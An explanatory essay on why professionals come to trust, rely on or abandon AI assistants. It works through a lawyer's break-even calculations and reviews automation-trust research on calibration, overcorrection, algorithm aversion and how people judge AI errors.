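# Why professionals lose trust in AI assistants, and what it means for oversight

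## What trust, reliance and disuse mean, with a worked example

AI assistants are programs, mostly built on large language models, that draft text, write code, summarise documents and answer questions. Professionals quickly began using them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some later used them less or stopped, and others kept using them but trusted the output less. Psychologists and engineers had seen the same behaviour decades earlier in people working with autopilots, alarms and automated industrial equipment, and most of the terms for it come from their work.

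Consider a company lawyer who gets an AI assistant in March and has it summarize the terms of every supplier contract she receives. In May she finds a wrong termination date in a summary she had nearly sent on, and a few days later she finds another that omits a cap on liability. By June she is reading the contracts herself again. Two errors are little evidence of whether that was wise. To judge her decision, an outsider would need to know how long she takes to summarize a contract herself and how long she takes to check a summary, how many of the assistant's summaries were fit to use, how many errors she missed, and what such an error costs the company. They would also need to know whether the product changed between March and June, and whether she stopped using the assistant altogether or only for summaries.

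### Attitude and behaviour

Trust here means a person's expectation that the assistant will do a given task well. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on the assistant's output, a behaviour that can be observed in logs and choices. This distinction follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that brought together work on trust between people and trust in machines. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

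*Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) analyzes such a case. Five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter alone while also typing commands to four other craft. The designers expected them to switch on the autopilot before each bout of typing and take back control afterwards. None of them did. Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, a bout of typing lasted 5 to 15, and some of the commands could not wait. The autopilot's top speed was also only three quarters of what a pilot could reach by hand. Kirlik's model of the task suggested that many of the participants may well have been right not to use the autopilot as the designers expected. He gave the example of multiplying 28 by 34, where a computer is far faster than a person, but the time spent writing a program to do it cancels the gain.

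So the lawyer's log falling to zero in June does not by itself show that her trust fell. Researchers also make the opposite mistake of treating use as evidence of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found that studies of programmers often measure trust by the share of suggestions a programmer accepts. But time pressure, the kind of task and the consequences of a mistake also affect that share.

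Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks the tool is and how reliable it is on the task in question. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the tool's reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their terms, trust with high functional specificity differs from one function to the next, so the lawyer might trust the assistant with a covering letter but not with a liability clause. Trust with high temporal specificity keeps up with changes in the assistant's abilities. A person can judge an assistant roughly correctly overall and still be badly calibrated on each thing it does.

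Overcorrection is a fall in trust or use larger than the observed errors justify. If the lawyer began by thinking 95% of the summaries were usable, and 70% were, then lowering that estimate to 70% is learning, while lowering it to 30% is overcorrection. An observer can't tell which has happened from the size of the drop without measuring how many summaries are usable, and that takes more cases than most people collect. Under the standard formula that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts, finding no faults in twenty carefully checked drafts rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The lawyer's enthusiasm in April may have been based on less evidence than that.

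Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which is at the right level, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. The same distinction applies to distrust. Someone who stops using an assistant after reading about a scandal at a different company may turn out to be right about the product, but only by luck.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its main classification in 1997, in *Humans and Automation*. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, seen in poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the automation, who may then misuse or disuse it. It would be abuse if a firm gave every lawyer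 an assistant, halved the time allowed for each contract and left no hours for checking, however its lawyers then behaved.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, gives a test for disuse and misuse. Leaving a tool alone is disuse only if relying on it would have brought a better result, and relying on it is misuse only if ignoring it would have. By that standard, the helicopter pilots who left the autopilot off were probably not disusing it.

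The Army report also describes experiments in which the same kind of aid led to both misuse and disuse. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. A computer program also judged each picture. When participants saw the program's verdict before answering, they were wrong on 27% of the pictures it had misjudged and 13% of those it had judged correctly, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other studies, participants saw the verdict only after answering. They then chose whether the number of cafeteria coupons they earned would depend on their own answers or the program's on ten randomly selected trials. Of those who had learned that the program did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own answers. The participants were students using a simple aid, so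 these percentages should not be applied to lawyers using language models. The results also come from separate studies with similar procedures, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence that people's willingness to rely on a machine depends on when they see its answer.

### What a person drops

Abandonment means stopping or sharply cutting use of a tool after adopting it, whether or not that was wise. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (Du and He, 2026) defines discontinuance in much the same way and distinguishes it from never adopting a tool, because people who stop can judge the tool from experience.

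The lawyer might have abandoned any of several things, and each shows up differently in the data. If she drops one task but still uses the assistant for letters, her activity falls but she remains a customer. If she drops the product, she adds to its churn, the share of users who leave or cancel payment in a given period. But she may be switching, which means making another company's assistant her main one, often while keeping the old one. In that case, it would be wrong to read her departure as a loss of faith. Dropping all AI tools is closest to what people usually mean by giving up on AI, but it is the hardest to observe because vendors can't see what their former customers do elsewhere. Finally, her firm may cancel its AI project over cost or legal risk without asking her, and she may carry on with her own account.

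### A break-even calculation

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With the assistant, writing the request takes 10 minutes and checking the result takes v minutes. The output is usable with probability p; otherwise the lawyer throws it away and does the task herself. On average the assisted route takes

10 + v + (1 − p) × 60 minutes.

Let p be 0.7. If she can check a summary in 20 minutes, the average is 10 + 20 + 18 = 48 minutes and the assistant saves her 12. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 68 and she is better off without the assistant, even though it is equally good in both cases. In general, the assistant saves time when the checking time v is less than 60p − 10, which is 32 minutes at p = 0.7. A lawyer who knows the standard form by heart can therefore be right to keep using the assistant while a colleague with unfamiliar contracts is right to stop.

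Task length also matters. On a 15-minute job with the same 10 minutes of prompting and the same p, checking would have to take under half a minute for the assistant to save time. A sensible user might therefore use the assistant only for longer jobs.

*GDPval*, a study from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), applied the same expression to real work. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own occupations, and other professionals compared the models' results with human ones without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the timing analysis, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task by hand and 109 to review a model's attempt. GPT-4o's work beat the expert's 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried GPT-4o once, reviewed its work and redid the task whenever that work lost would have been slower than working unaided, at 0.87 times the speed.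 With GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the expert would have been slightly faster, at 1.12 times the speed.

Both figures are somewhat pessimistic because they count any output that did not beat the expert's as worthless. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often rated them acceptable but subpar. Lijo recalculated the GPT-5 figure without assuming a full redo and got a range from 1.12 to 3.56. Generation and review time set the upper limit, so greater accuracy cannot raise it within this workflow. In the lawyer's case, the limit is 60 / 30, or twice as fast, even if every summary is perfect.

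The probability p also changes with each new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% on the same benchmark, but that figure includes ties, so it isn't directly comparable to GPT-5's 39%. If a tie counts as usable, and review and generation take as long as they did for GPT-5, the expression gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. Someone who stopped using AI assistants when GPT-4o was current may have been right at the time but wrong not to try later models.

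### When checking misses faults

The calculation so far assumes that the lawyer catches every fault, which is unrealistic. Let d be the share of faulty outputs she catches, and L the minutes lost to each one she misses. The last term becomes (1 − p) × [60d + L(1 − d)]. With 20 minutes of checking, d = 0.8 and L = 300, the total is 30 + 0.3 × (48 + 60) = 62.4 minutes. That is longer than the 60 minutes the work takes by hand, so she is again right to stop using the assistant. The table keeps p at 0.7 and L at 300, and compares every row with 60 minutes of work by hand, which is assumed for simplicity to contain no faults.

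| How the lawyer checks | Minutes of checking | Share of faults caught | Expected total, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly, missing nothing | 20 | 100% | 48 |
| Slowly, missing nothing | 40 | 100% | 68 |
| Quickly, missing one fault in five | 20 | 80% | 62.4 |
| Quickly, missing one fault in ten | 20 | 90% | 55.2 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0% | 100 |

A lawyer whose catch rate is just above about 83% should keep the assistant and one just below should drop it, though neither could easily tell which side she was on. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. In its model, a rational worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how hard to verify the result. Arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour, even without bias. Two competent colleagues can therefore disagree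 about an assistant without either having misjudged it.

It also matters who bears L. Of the 62.4 minutes in the third row, the lawyer spends 44.4 herself. The other 18 are the average time lost to missed faults, and they may fall on whoever finds the wrong date a year later. Counting only her own time, she saves more than a quarter of an hour per contract. Lijo describes two analysts who use the same model for a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and finishes in 6, with both errors still in it. A study that measured only time would rate the second as the greater success.

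Lijo's remedy is to report a break-even defect cost, the loss from a missed error at which a tool is no longer worth using. In the third row, the lawyer saves 15.6 minutes and lets through six faulty summaries in every hundred, so the break-even cost is 15.6 / 0.06, or 260 minutes. If correcting a faulty summary takes less than that, she should keep using the tool. With L at 300, she should stop. Lijo calculated the same number for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner than colleagues without it, but their error rate was 14 to 25 percentage points higher. The assistant was worth using only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

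Trusting an assistant too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model of checking, with faults that take five minutes to find on average, a user who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to missed faults. A user who believes it is ten times too high loses about 7 minutes to needless checking. Someone who abandons a useful assistant altogether loses all the time it would have saved, which in the table is at most 12 minutes per contract. By comparison, a user who accepts the output without effective checking ends up 40 minutes per contract worse off than if they had worked by hand. If errors did less harm or the assistant were better, abandoning it could become the more wasteful mistake.

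### Why an average can fall when nobody changes their mind

Logs and timings of this sort are scarce, and much of the public evidence on trust comes from surveys that use a new sample of users each time. Suppose 100 people at a firm use an assistant and 60% trust it. The firm then extends it to 50 reluctant colleagues, 20% of whom trust it. In the next survey, 70 of the 150 users, or 47%, trust the assistant. Trust appears to have dropped by 13 points, though none of the original users has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average caused by who joins or leaves it.

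Departures have the opposite effect. If 30 of the 40 doubters among the original 100 stop using the assistant, a survey of the remaining users will show that 60 out of 70, or 86%, trust it, and a manager might mistake that for growing trust. Surveying the same people both times, including those who stopped using the assistant, avoids the problem.

A person's reported trust in AI can fall even when her opinion of the assistant on each task stays the same. Suppose the lawyer believes, correctly and throughout, that the assistant gets 90% of letters and 50% of contract summaries right. While four fifths of the work she gives it is letters and the rest is contract summaries, her overall impression will be near 82%. Once four fifths is contract summaries, it will be near 58%, and her answers to a question about whether she trusts AI will show a loss of trust.

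## The view that falling trust is accurate learning

The company lawyer had not checked any of her assistant's work on supplier contracts when she started using it, so her opinion of it in March could only have come from demonstrations, colleagues' remarks and her experience with other software. By June she had compared its summaries with real contracts, and the simplest explanation for her change of mind is that she knew more about it. If this explanation holds generally, trust should rise as people use a good tool and fall as they use a bad one. It should also differ between a tool's functions and change less as people gain experience.

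Lee and See explain why early trust is partly a guess. They divide the information behind trust into performance (what the tool has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). New users have seen little of the tool's performance, but someone has usually told them what it is for, so their trust can begin as faith in that description. Reputation, gossip and experience with similar tools also shape early trust.

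Experience can improve the resolution of a person's trust as well as its calibration. Lee and See describe resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. A lawyer has poor resolution if she trusts an assistant that gets half its summaries right almost as much as one that gets nearly all of them right. Lee and See don't think people reach good calibration or resolution by calculation. In their account, expected-value reasoning describes the trust a person ought to have, while actual trust also depends heavily on emotion and rules of thumb. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether this rougher process produces accurate trust.

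### Experiments in a simulated dairy

John Lee and Neville Moray collected much of the early evidence with a simulated pasteurization plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes their 1992 experiment, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater that could each run automatically or by hand. Participants completed 60 trials over three days, including 10 for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gently while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

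Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998) reproduce in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance is a percentage of the best possible output. Fault codes 1 to 4 stand for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in what the pump delivered. If performance stays at 80 and trust has settled at 9.1, a size 4 fault lasting one trial lowers trust to 6.2. Trust then recovers to 8.6 after the next trial and 8.8 after the second. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling toward 5.0. If the continuing fault also cuts performance to 60, trust falls toward 2.7, and operators who find a way to restore output regain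 the 2.3-point difference. This fits the pattern Lee and See report, in which trust declines under a lasting fault until operators understand it and learn to work around it.

Several other results from these simulations look like learning. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in others that worked independently. A small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large constant one, which makes sense because an operator can correct for a constant error. Similarly, an assistant that always leaves out liability caps is easier to use safely than one that leaves out a different clause each time.

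*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a similar task in which any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators were right to trust the pump less, because a pump that misses its setting is faulty even if the operator makes up for it elsewhere. But the result doesn't show whether their trust fell by the right amount.

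Trust also tended not to return fully to its earlier level after a fault, which may be reasonable too. By the formula Lijo uses for AI drafts, 25 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. An operator who sees a failure on the 26th trial has learned that the pump can fail, and a few good trials afterwards don't change that.

The idea that trust begins as faith and later comes to rest on evidence has weaker support. Muir and Moray reported that faith mattered most at first, then dependability, then predictability. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated their task with 12 male students and later with a group of engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Faults reduced trust relatively little in these replications, and later error-free experience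 could restore it.

### Who took manual control

The plant experiments also show why two people who trust a machine equally may use it differently. For his doctoral thesis, John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, asked operators to rate their confidence in controlling the plant by hand as well as their trust in the automatic controllers. The equation he and Moray published in 1994 has this form, where T is trust and SC is self-confidence:

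automatic use now = a × previous automatic use + b × (T − SC) + c × individual bias + random variation

An operator whose trust is 6 tends to take manual control if their self-confidence is 8, and to leave the controller on if it is 4. The equation includes previous use because people tend to keep doing what they were doing. The individual bias corresponded to each operator's general attitude toward automation. Together these terms accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

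Lee and See describe a study that found the same pattern among drivers using a navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were highly confident in their own route-finding, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. By this logic, a lawyer who knows supplier contracts well should give up on a mediocre assistant sooner than a colleague who is new to such contracts, even if both lawyers agree about how good the assistant is.

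But this makes accurate learning harder, because a person has to judge both the tool and herself correctly. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more confident in their own ability than in automation that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of research on automation that people can turn on and off. In that research, a combination of trust and self-confidence affected whether people used the automation, but its accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. If accuracy affects the decision only through people's impressions of it, they can follow a sensible rule for choosing and still make the wrong choice.

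### Updating trust after each result

Two faults in 60 trials are too few to show whether people can learn a tool's error rate. Yang and colleagues used an algorithm that failed far more often. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then tested their memory of the pictures in 40 trials. On each trial, participants chose between two images, saw the algorithm's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

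After the last trial, average trust on a 100-point scale was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Before the task, the groups were almost equally willing to trust machines in general, with the 70% group, which got the worst aid, scoring slightly higher than the others. So 40 trials of experience were enough for the groups with better aids to trust them more. The exact scores are less informative, because a longer questionnaire given afterwards produced averages of 51, 54 and 65.

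Correct recommendations raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. This heavier weighting of failures may itself be a bias. Trust also depended on more than the number of errors. When participants had first picked the right image, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it, although the algorithm had made the same mistake in both cases.

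Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, had already proposed a rule for how trust changes with each result. It keeps two running totals, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence, and predicts that

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to β, so failures can count for more than successes. Because the weights accumulate, a person's current trust depends on their earlier trust. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the weights at 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. The table applies these weights to someone who starts with α at 160 and β at 40.

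| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Success | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Success | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| Failure | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| Success | 220 | 90 | 71% |
| Success | 240 | 90 | 73% |
| Failure | 240 | 140 | 63% |

As the totals grow, each new result changes trust less. The first failure in the table lowers trust by 14 points. After 100 tasks with 80 successes, trust would be 63%, and another failure would lower it by only about 1 point.

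The rule also makes precise the claim that early trust is a guess and later trust is knowledge. Suppose each success or failure has a weight of 20. The starting totals of 160 and 40 are then equivalent to eight imagined successes and two failures. After ten real tasks, the guess and the evidence count equally, and after a hundred, the guess makes up only one eleventh of the total. Trust ends up at the tool's true reliability even if the guess was very wrong.

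With unequal weights, trust still settles, but in the wrong place. If r is the tool's reliability, the rule converges on

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight).

A user who gives each correct answer a weight of 20 and each error a weight of 50 would estimate that a tool with 80% accuracy is right about 62% of the time. They would rank tools correctly but underestimate the accuracy of all of them except a perfect one.

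Guo and Yang tested the rule on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. For most of them, failures did weigh more than successes. The rule's predictions were off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation, though both used new trust ratings from each person every ten trials. Not everyone learned this way. Some people's trust kept swinging up and down, and four people almost always reported very low trust.

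### When ignoring a tool is the right response

For some tools, low trust is accurate. A 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which combined earlier experiments on imperfect aids, found that an aid improved people's performance if its reliability was above about 70%. Using a less reliable aid could leave them worse off than having none. Yang and colleagues chose reliabilities of 70% and above because of this finding.

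This threshold is an average, so it shouldn't be used to decide individual cases. Lee and See found estimates of 60%, 70% and 90% for the level of reliability at which trust itself starts to fall quickly, and concluded that no single level leads to distrust. The reliability an assistant needs to be useful also varies. By the lawyer's break-even calculation, more than 50% of the summaries have to be usable if checking takes 20 minutes, and more than 83% if it takes 40.

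Warnings can deserve even less trust. Suppose one contract in a thousand has the wrong billing address, and the assistant flags 95% of those contracts along with 5% of the correct ones. It will raise about 51 flags per thousand contracts, and on average only one will be right. If each flag takes 10 minutes to investigate, ignoring them all is the better policy unless missing an error is worse than losing about nine hours of work. Missing a wrong address probably isn't that bad. If the flags were for a hidden promise to pay another company's debts, she should investigate every one.

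The absence of a flag is much better evidence than a flag. In this example, an unflagged contract has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing the error. The lawyer could reasonably dismiss nearly every warning and still rely on the system when it gives none, so a log of her dismissals would make her look far more distrustful than she is. Lee and See make a related distinction between automation that signals when something is wrong and automation that signals when all is well, and cite an experiment in which people responded more cautiously to the first kind. They also cite Moray's suggestion that people who miss some failures may still be monitoring optimally, because constant checking has drawbacks too.

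Hearsay can distort this learning, however. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

### Learning to follow better advice

If people learn accurately, good advice should influence them more as they gain experience with it. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarizes six credit-rating studies that tested this over three sessions. In 30 rounds, participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI's estimate and chose whether to adjust their own. They also received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's.

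Over time, participants' first estimates, made before they saw the AI's advice, moved closer to the AI's estimates. This suggests that they were learning about credit ratings as well as about the AI. They also came to rely more on the advice, and their accuracy improved. But their final answers usually stayed closer to their own first estimates than to the AI's, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Participants who moved further toward the AI's estimates made smaller errors, so the others probably adjusted too little.

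Participants also anchored on their own estimates when the advice came from a person, slightly more than when it came from an AI. Replications with full-time employees produced broadly similar results. When participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year, they were much more likely to follow the AI if its estimate was close to that rating, and relied on their own judgement if the two conflicted. People in these studies learned in the right direction but not far enough, and an observer could easily have mistaken their remaining caution for a considered judgement about the AI.

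### What happens without feedback

In the picture-recognition and credit-rating experiments, participants found out how they had done. Guo and Yang also assume in their rule that users see each result immediately, and list delayed results as a problem for future research. In an experiment without such feedback, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University raised an automated aid's reliability from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Participants' trust fell throughout, even after the aid became perfectly reliable.

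People who were counting successes and failures would not do that. If reliability rose steadily and a participant saw every result, then with the starting values and weights from the table, trust would fall to about 37% after some 60 trials and climb to 55% by the end, despite the heavy weight on failures. The researchers suggest that participants decided early on that the aid was not worth considering and stopped checking its performance. That opinion may have been accurate at the start, when the aid was right only half the time, but it was badly wrong by the end.

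Lee and See describe this process as a loop. People don't use a tool they distrust, so they see little of what it can do, and their trust has no chance to grow. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on a tool and another to abandon it. The loop is strongest for automation that carries out actions, because people can see how well it works only by letting it act. The loop doesn't have to start while people are still watching the automation. In the last of four experiments in Lee's thesis, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

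Professionals who keep using an assistant have a different problem, because a fault they miss looks like a success. If a share p of the output is usable and the user catches a share d of the faults, the apparent success rate is

p + (1 − p) × (1 − d).

Suppose 70% of the summaries the assistant writes for the lawyer are usable. If she catches 80% of the faulty ones, the assistant will appear to be right 76% of the time. A colleague who catches 20% of them will see a success rate of 94%, and one who never checks will see 100%. As they gain experience, each will become more confident in a different number. Some missed faults are discovered later, but a wrong termination date may go unnoticed until someone tries to end the contract, long after the lawyer has counted that summary as a success.

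Poor feedback has opposite effects on trust before and after someone stops using an AI tool. While people use the tool, they tend to trust it too much because they miss some of its faults. Even when the faults they do find lower their trust, it may not fall far enough. After they stop, they no longer see the tool's successes, so their trust can stay low even if it improves.

Product updates make accurate learning harder still. Suppose the lawyer sees every result and gives successes and failures equal weight. She starts with the same guess, worth eight successes and two failures, and uses the assistant for 100 contracts while it is 70% reliable. An update then raises its reliability to 90%. After another 100 contracts, Guo and Yang's rule would put her trust at 80%, about halfway to the new level. Lee and Moray's equation adapts faster, keeping about 6% of an old level of trust after five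 trials, but it also gives one recent fault far more influence. Forgetting old results quickly works better than averaging over a long history when the tool changes, but worse when it stays the same. Neither method helps someone who has stopped using the assistant, because she sees no new results.

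## The view that people overcorrect after seeing errors

A person can see every result and still react too strongly to errors. On this view, professionals often abandon an assistant because they hold it to a standard they would never apply to themselves. The lawyer who stopped using the assistant in June after two bad summaries has probably sent out a wrong date herself, but she did not stop reading contracts because of it.

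### Betting on the worse forecaster

The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies of people choosing between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school and predicted how past students had ranked in their class from eight facts such as test scores and work experience. Before choosing, some made 15 practice forecasts and saw how close they came, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

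People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who were shown both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, betting on the model would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. The pattern recurred when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

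Participants were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only its forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked for numerical estimates, and most of these became more accurate, which weakens the case that trust in the model fell too far. The table gives averages from the admissions study and the larger of two airline studies (1,036 participants).

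| Estimate of the model's performance | Control group | Saw the model | Saw the model and themselves | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 16 | 6 |
| Average error in a state's rank | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

People who had seen the model were still too optimistic about it by the first two measures and judged it too harshly only by the third. Airline forecasters who had seen both their own results and the model's still thought the model was more accurate. They estimated its average error at 6.5 ranks and their own, correctly, at 8.3. Many bet on themselves anyway, so the overcorrection was clearer in their reliance on the model than in their trust in it.

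Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, which would give them a reason to forgive their own mistakes. Self-confidence also affected their choices, as it did in John Lee's experiments with plant operators. When a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the bonus, participants became more confident in themselves and fewer chose the model.

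These participants were mostly students and online workers, and they had to accept all the forecasts from one source without adjusting any. The lawyer, by contrast, can correct a summary before she sends it on. Professionals might also behave worse than the students did. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and performed worse. Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. The firms without algorithms may never have tried one, so they may not have been reacting to errors.

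### High expectations and explanations

The control group's estimates in the table show how much people can expect of a machine they have never seen at work. *The role of trust in automation reliance*, a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues, describes how such expectations change after people see errors. In three studies, students did much the same soldier-spotting task as in the group's experiments for the US Army. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

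Explanations increased trust and reliance even when the extra trust was unwarranted. A good explanation of why assistants miss liability caps might therefore bring back lawyers who were right to stop using them, as well as those who had overreacted.

### Why a silly mistake costs more

Some errors damage trust more than others. In one experiment, people searched for targets with an automated aid that missed them either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In a follow-up, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. Both times, people trusted the aid less when it failed on easy trials.

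Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation they call human projection. They suggest that people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, as a school test assumes of a pupil, and that they expect it to find the same tasks hard that people do. In their model,

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI,

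where λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who projects completely.

Suppose the lawyer has a new trainee who is equally likely to be good or poor. Good trainees get 90% of summaries right and poor ones 50%, so she expects this one to get 70% right. The trainee then copies a supplier's name wrongly. If good trainees do that on 1% of contracts and poor ones on 10%, the chance that this one is good drops to 9%, and she should now expect 54% of the summaries to be right. A misread indemnity clause would be weaker evidence that the trainee is poor. If good trainees misread such clauses 40% of the time and poor ones 60%, her estimate should fall only to 66%.

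An AI assistant might be different from a trainee. Suppose good assistants get names wrong on 4% of contracts and poor ones on 5%, perhaps because both have trouble with scanned pages. One wrong name should then lower her estimate from 70% to 68%. If she reasons as she would about a trainee, her estimate will fall to 54%.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, solved 82% of them, and people recruited online solved 67%. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's performance. Their predictions averaged 80%, very close to its actual score, but were poorly calibrated on most individual problems. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, while it solved roughly 80% at every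 level of difficulty.

Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. By the researchers' fitted equation, failing a typical easy problem lowered the prediction about 5 percentage points more than failing a typical hard one, while solving a hard problem raised it about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Difficulty therefore mattered more after a success than after a failure, so judging ChatGPT by the difficulty of the problems it solves or fails could easily lead people to trust it too much.

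A separate group made the same predictions about human test-takers, and there the gap between easy and hard failures was about 11 points. Participants therefore did not penalize ChatGPT's silly mistakes more than a person's. They judged ChatGPT by a weaker form of a rule that works for people but did not fit this system. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the size of the mismatch will differ for later models.

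### Consequences for use

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment to test whether the kind of error affects what people do. They used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a set of prepared answers checked by humans. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful replies and two useless ones, all from real conversations. For one group, the useless replies were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. For the other, they were bizarre, such as answering the same car seat question with information about baby food brands. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless.

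The bizarre replies lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw bizarre replies chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey within three weeks, or about 6 people against 15, so the result for actual use is fragile. If the bizarreness of a mistake carries no information about Dewey's accuracy, the two groups should have reacted alike, so at least one of them was wrong. But the parents who saw understandable replies could have been too lenient.

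Projection can also make people's choices too extreme. Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity will find it hard to accept that an assistant is better than people at one task and worse at another. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that using the AI only where it is better is never a stable outcome for a person who projects completely. Not using it at all can always be stable, because of the loop that Lee and See described.

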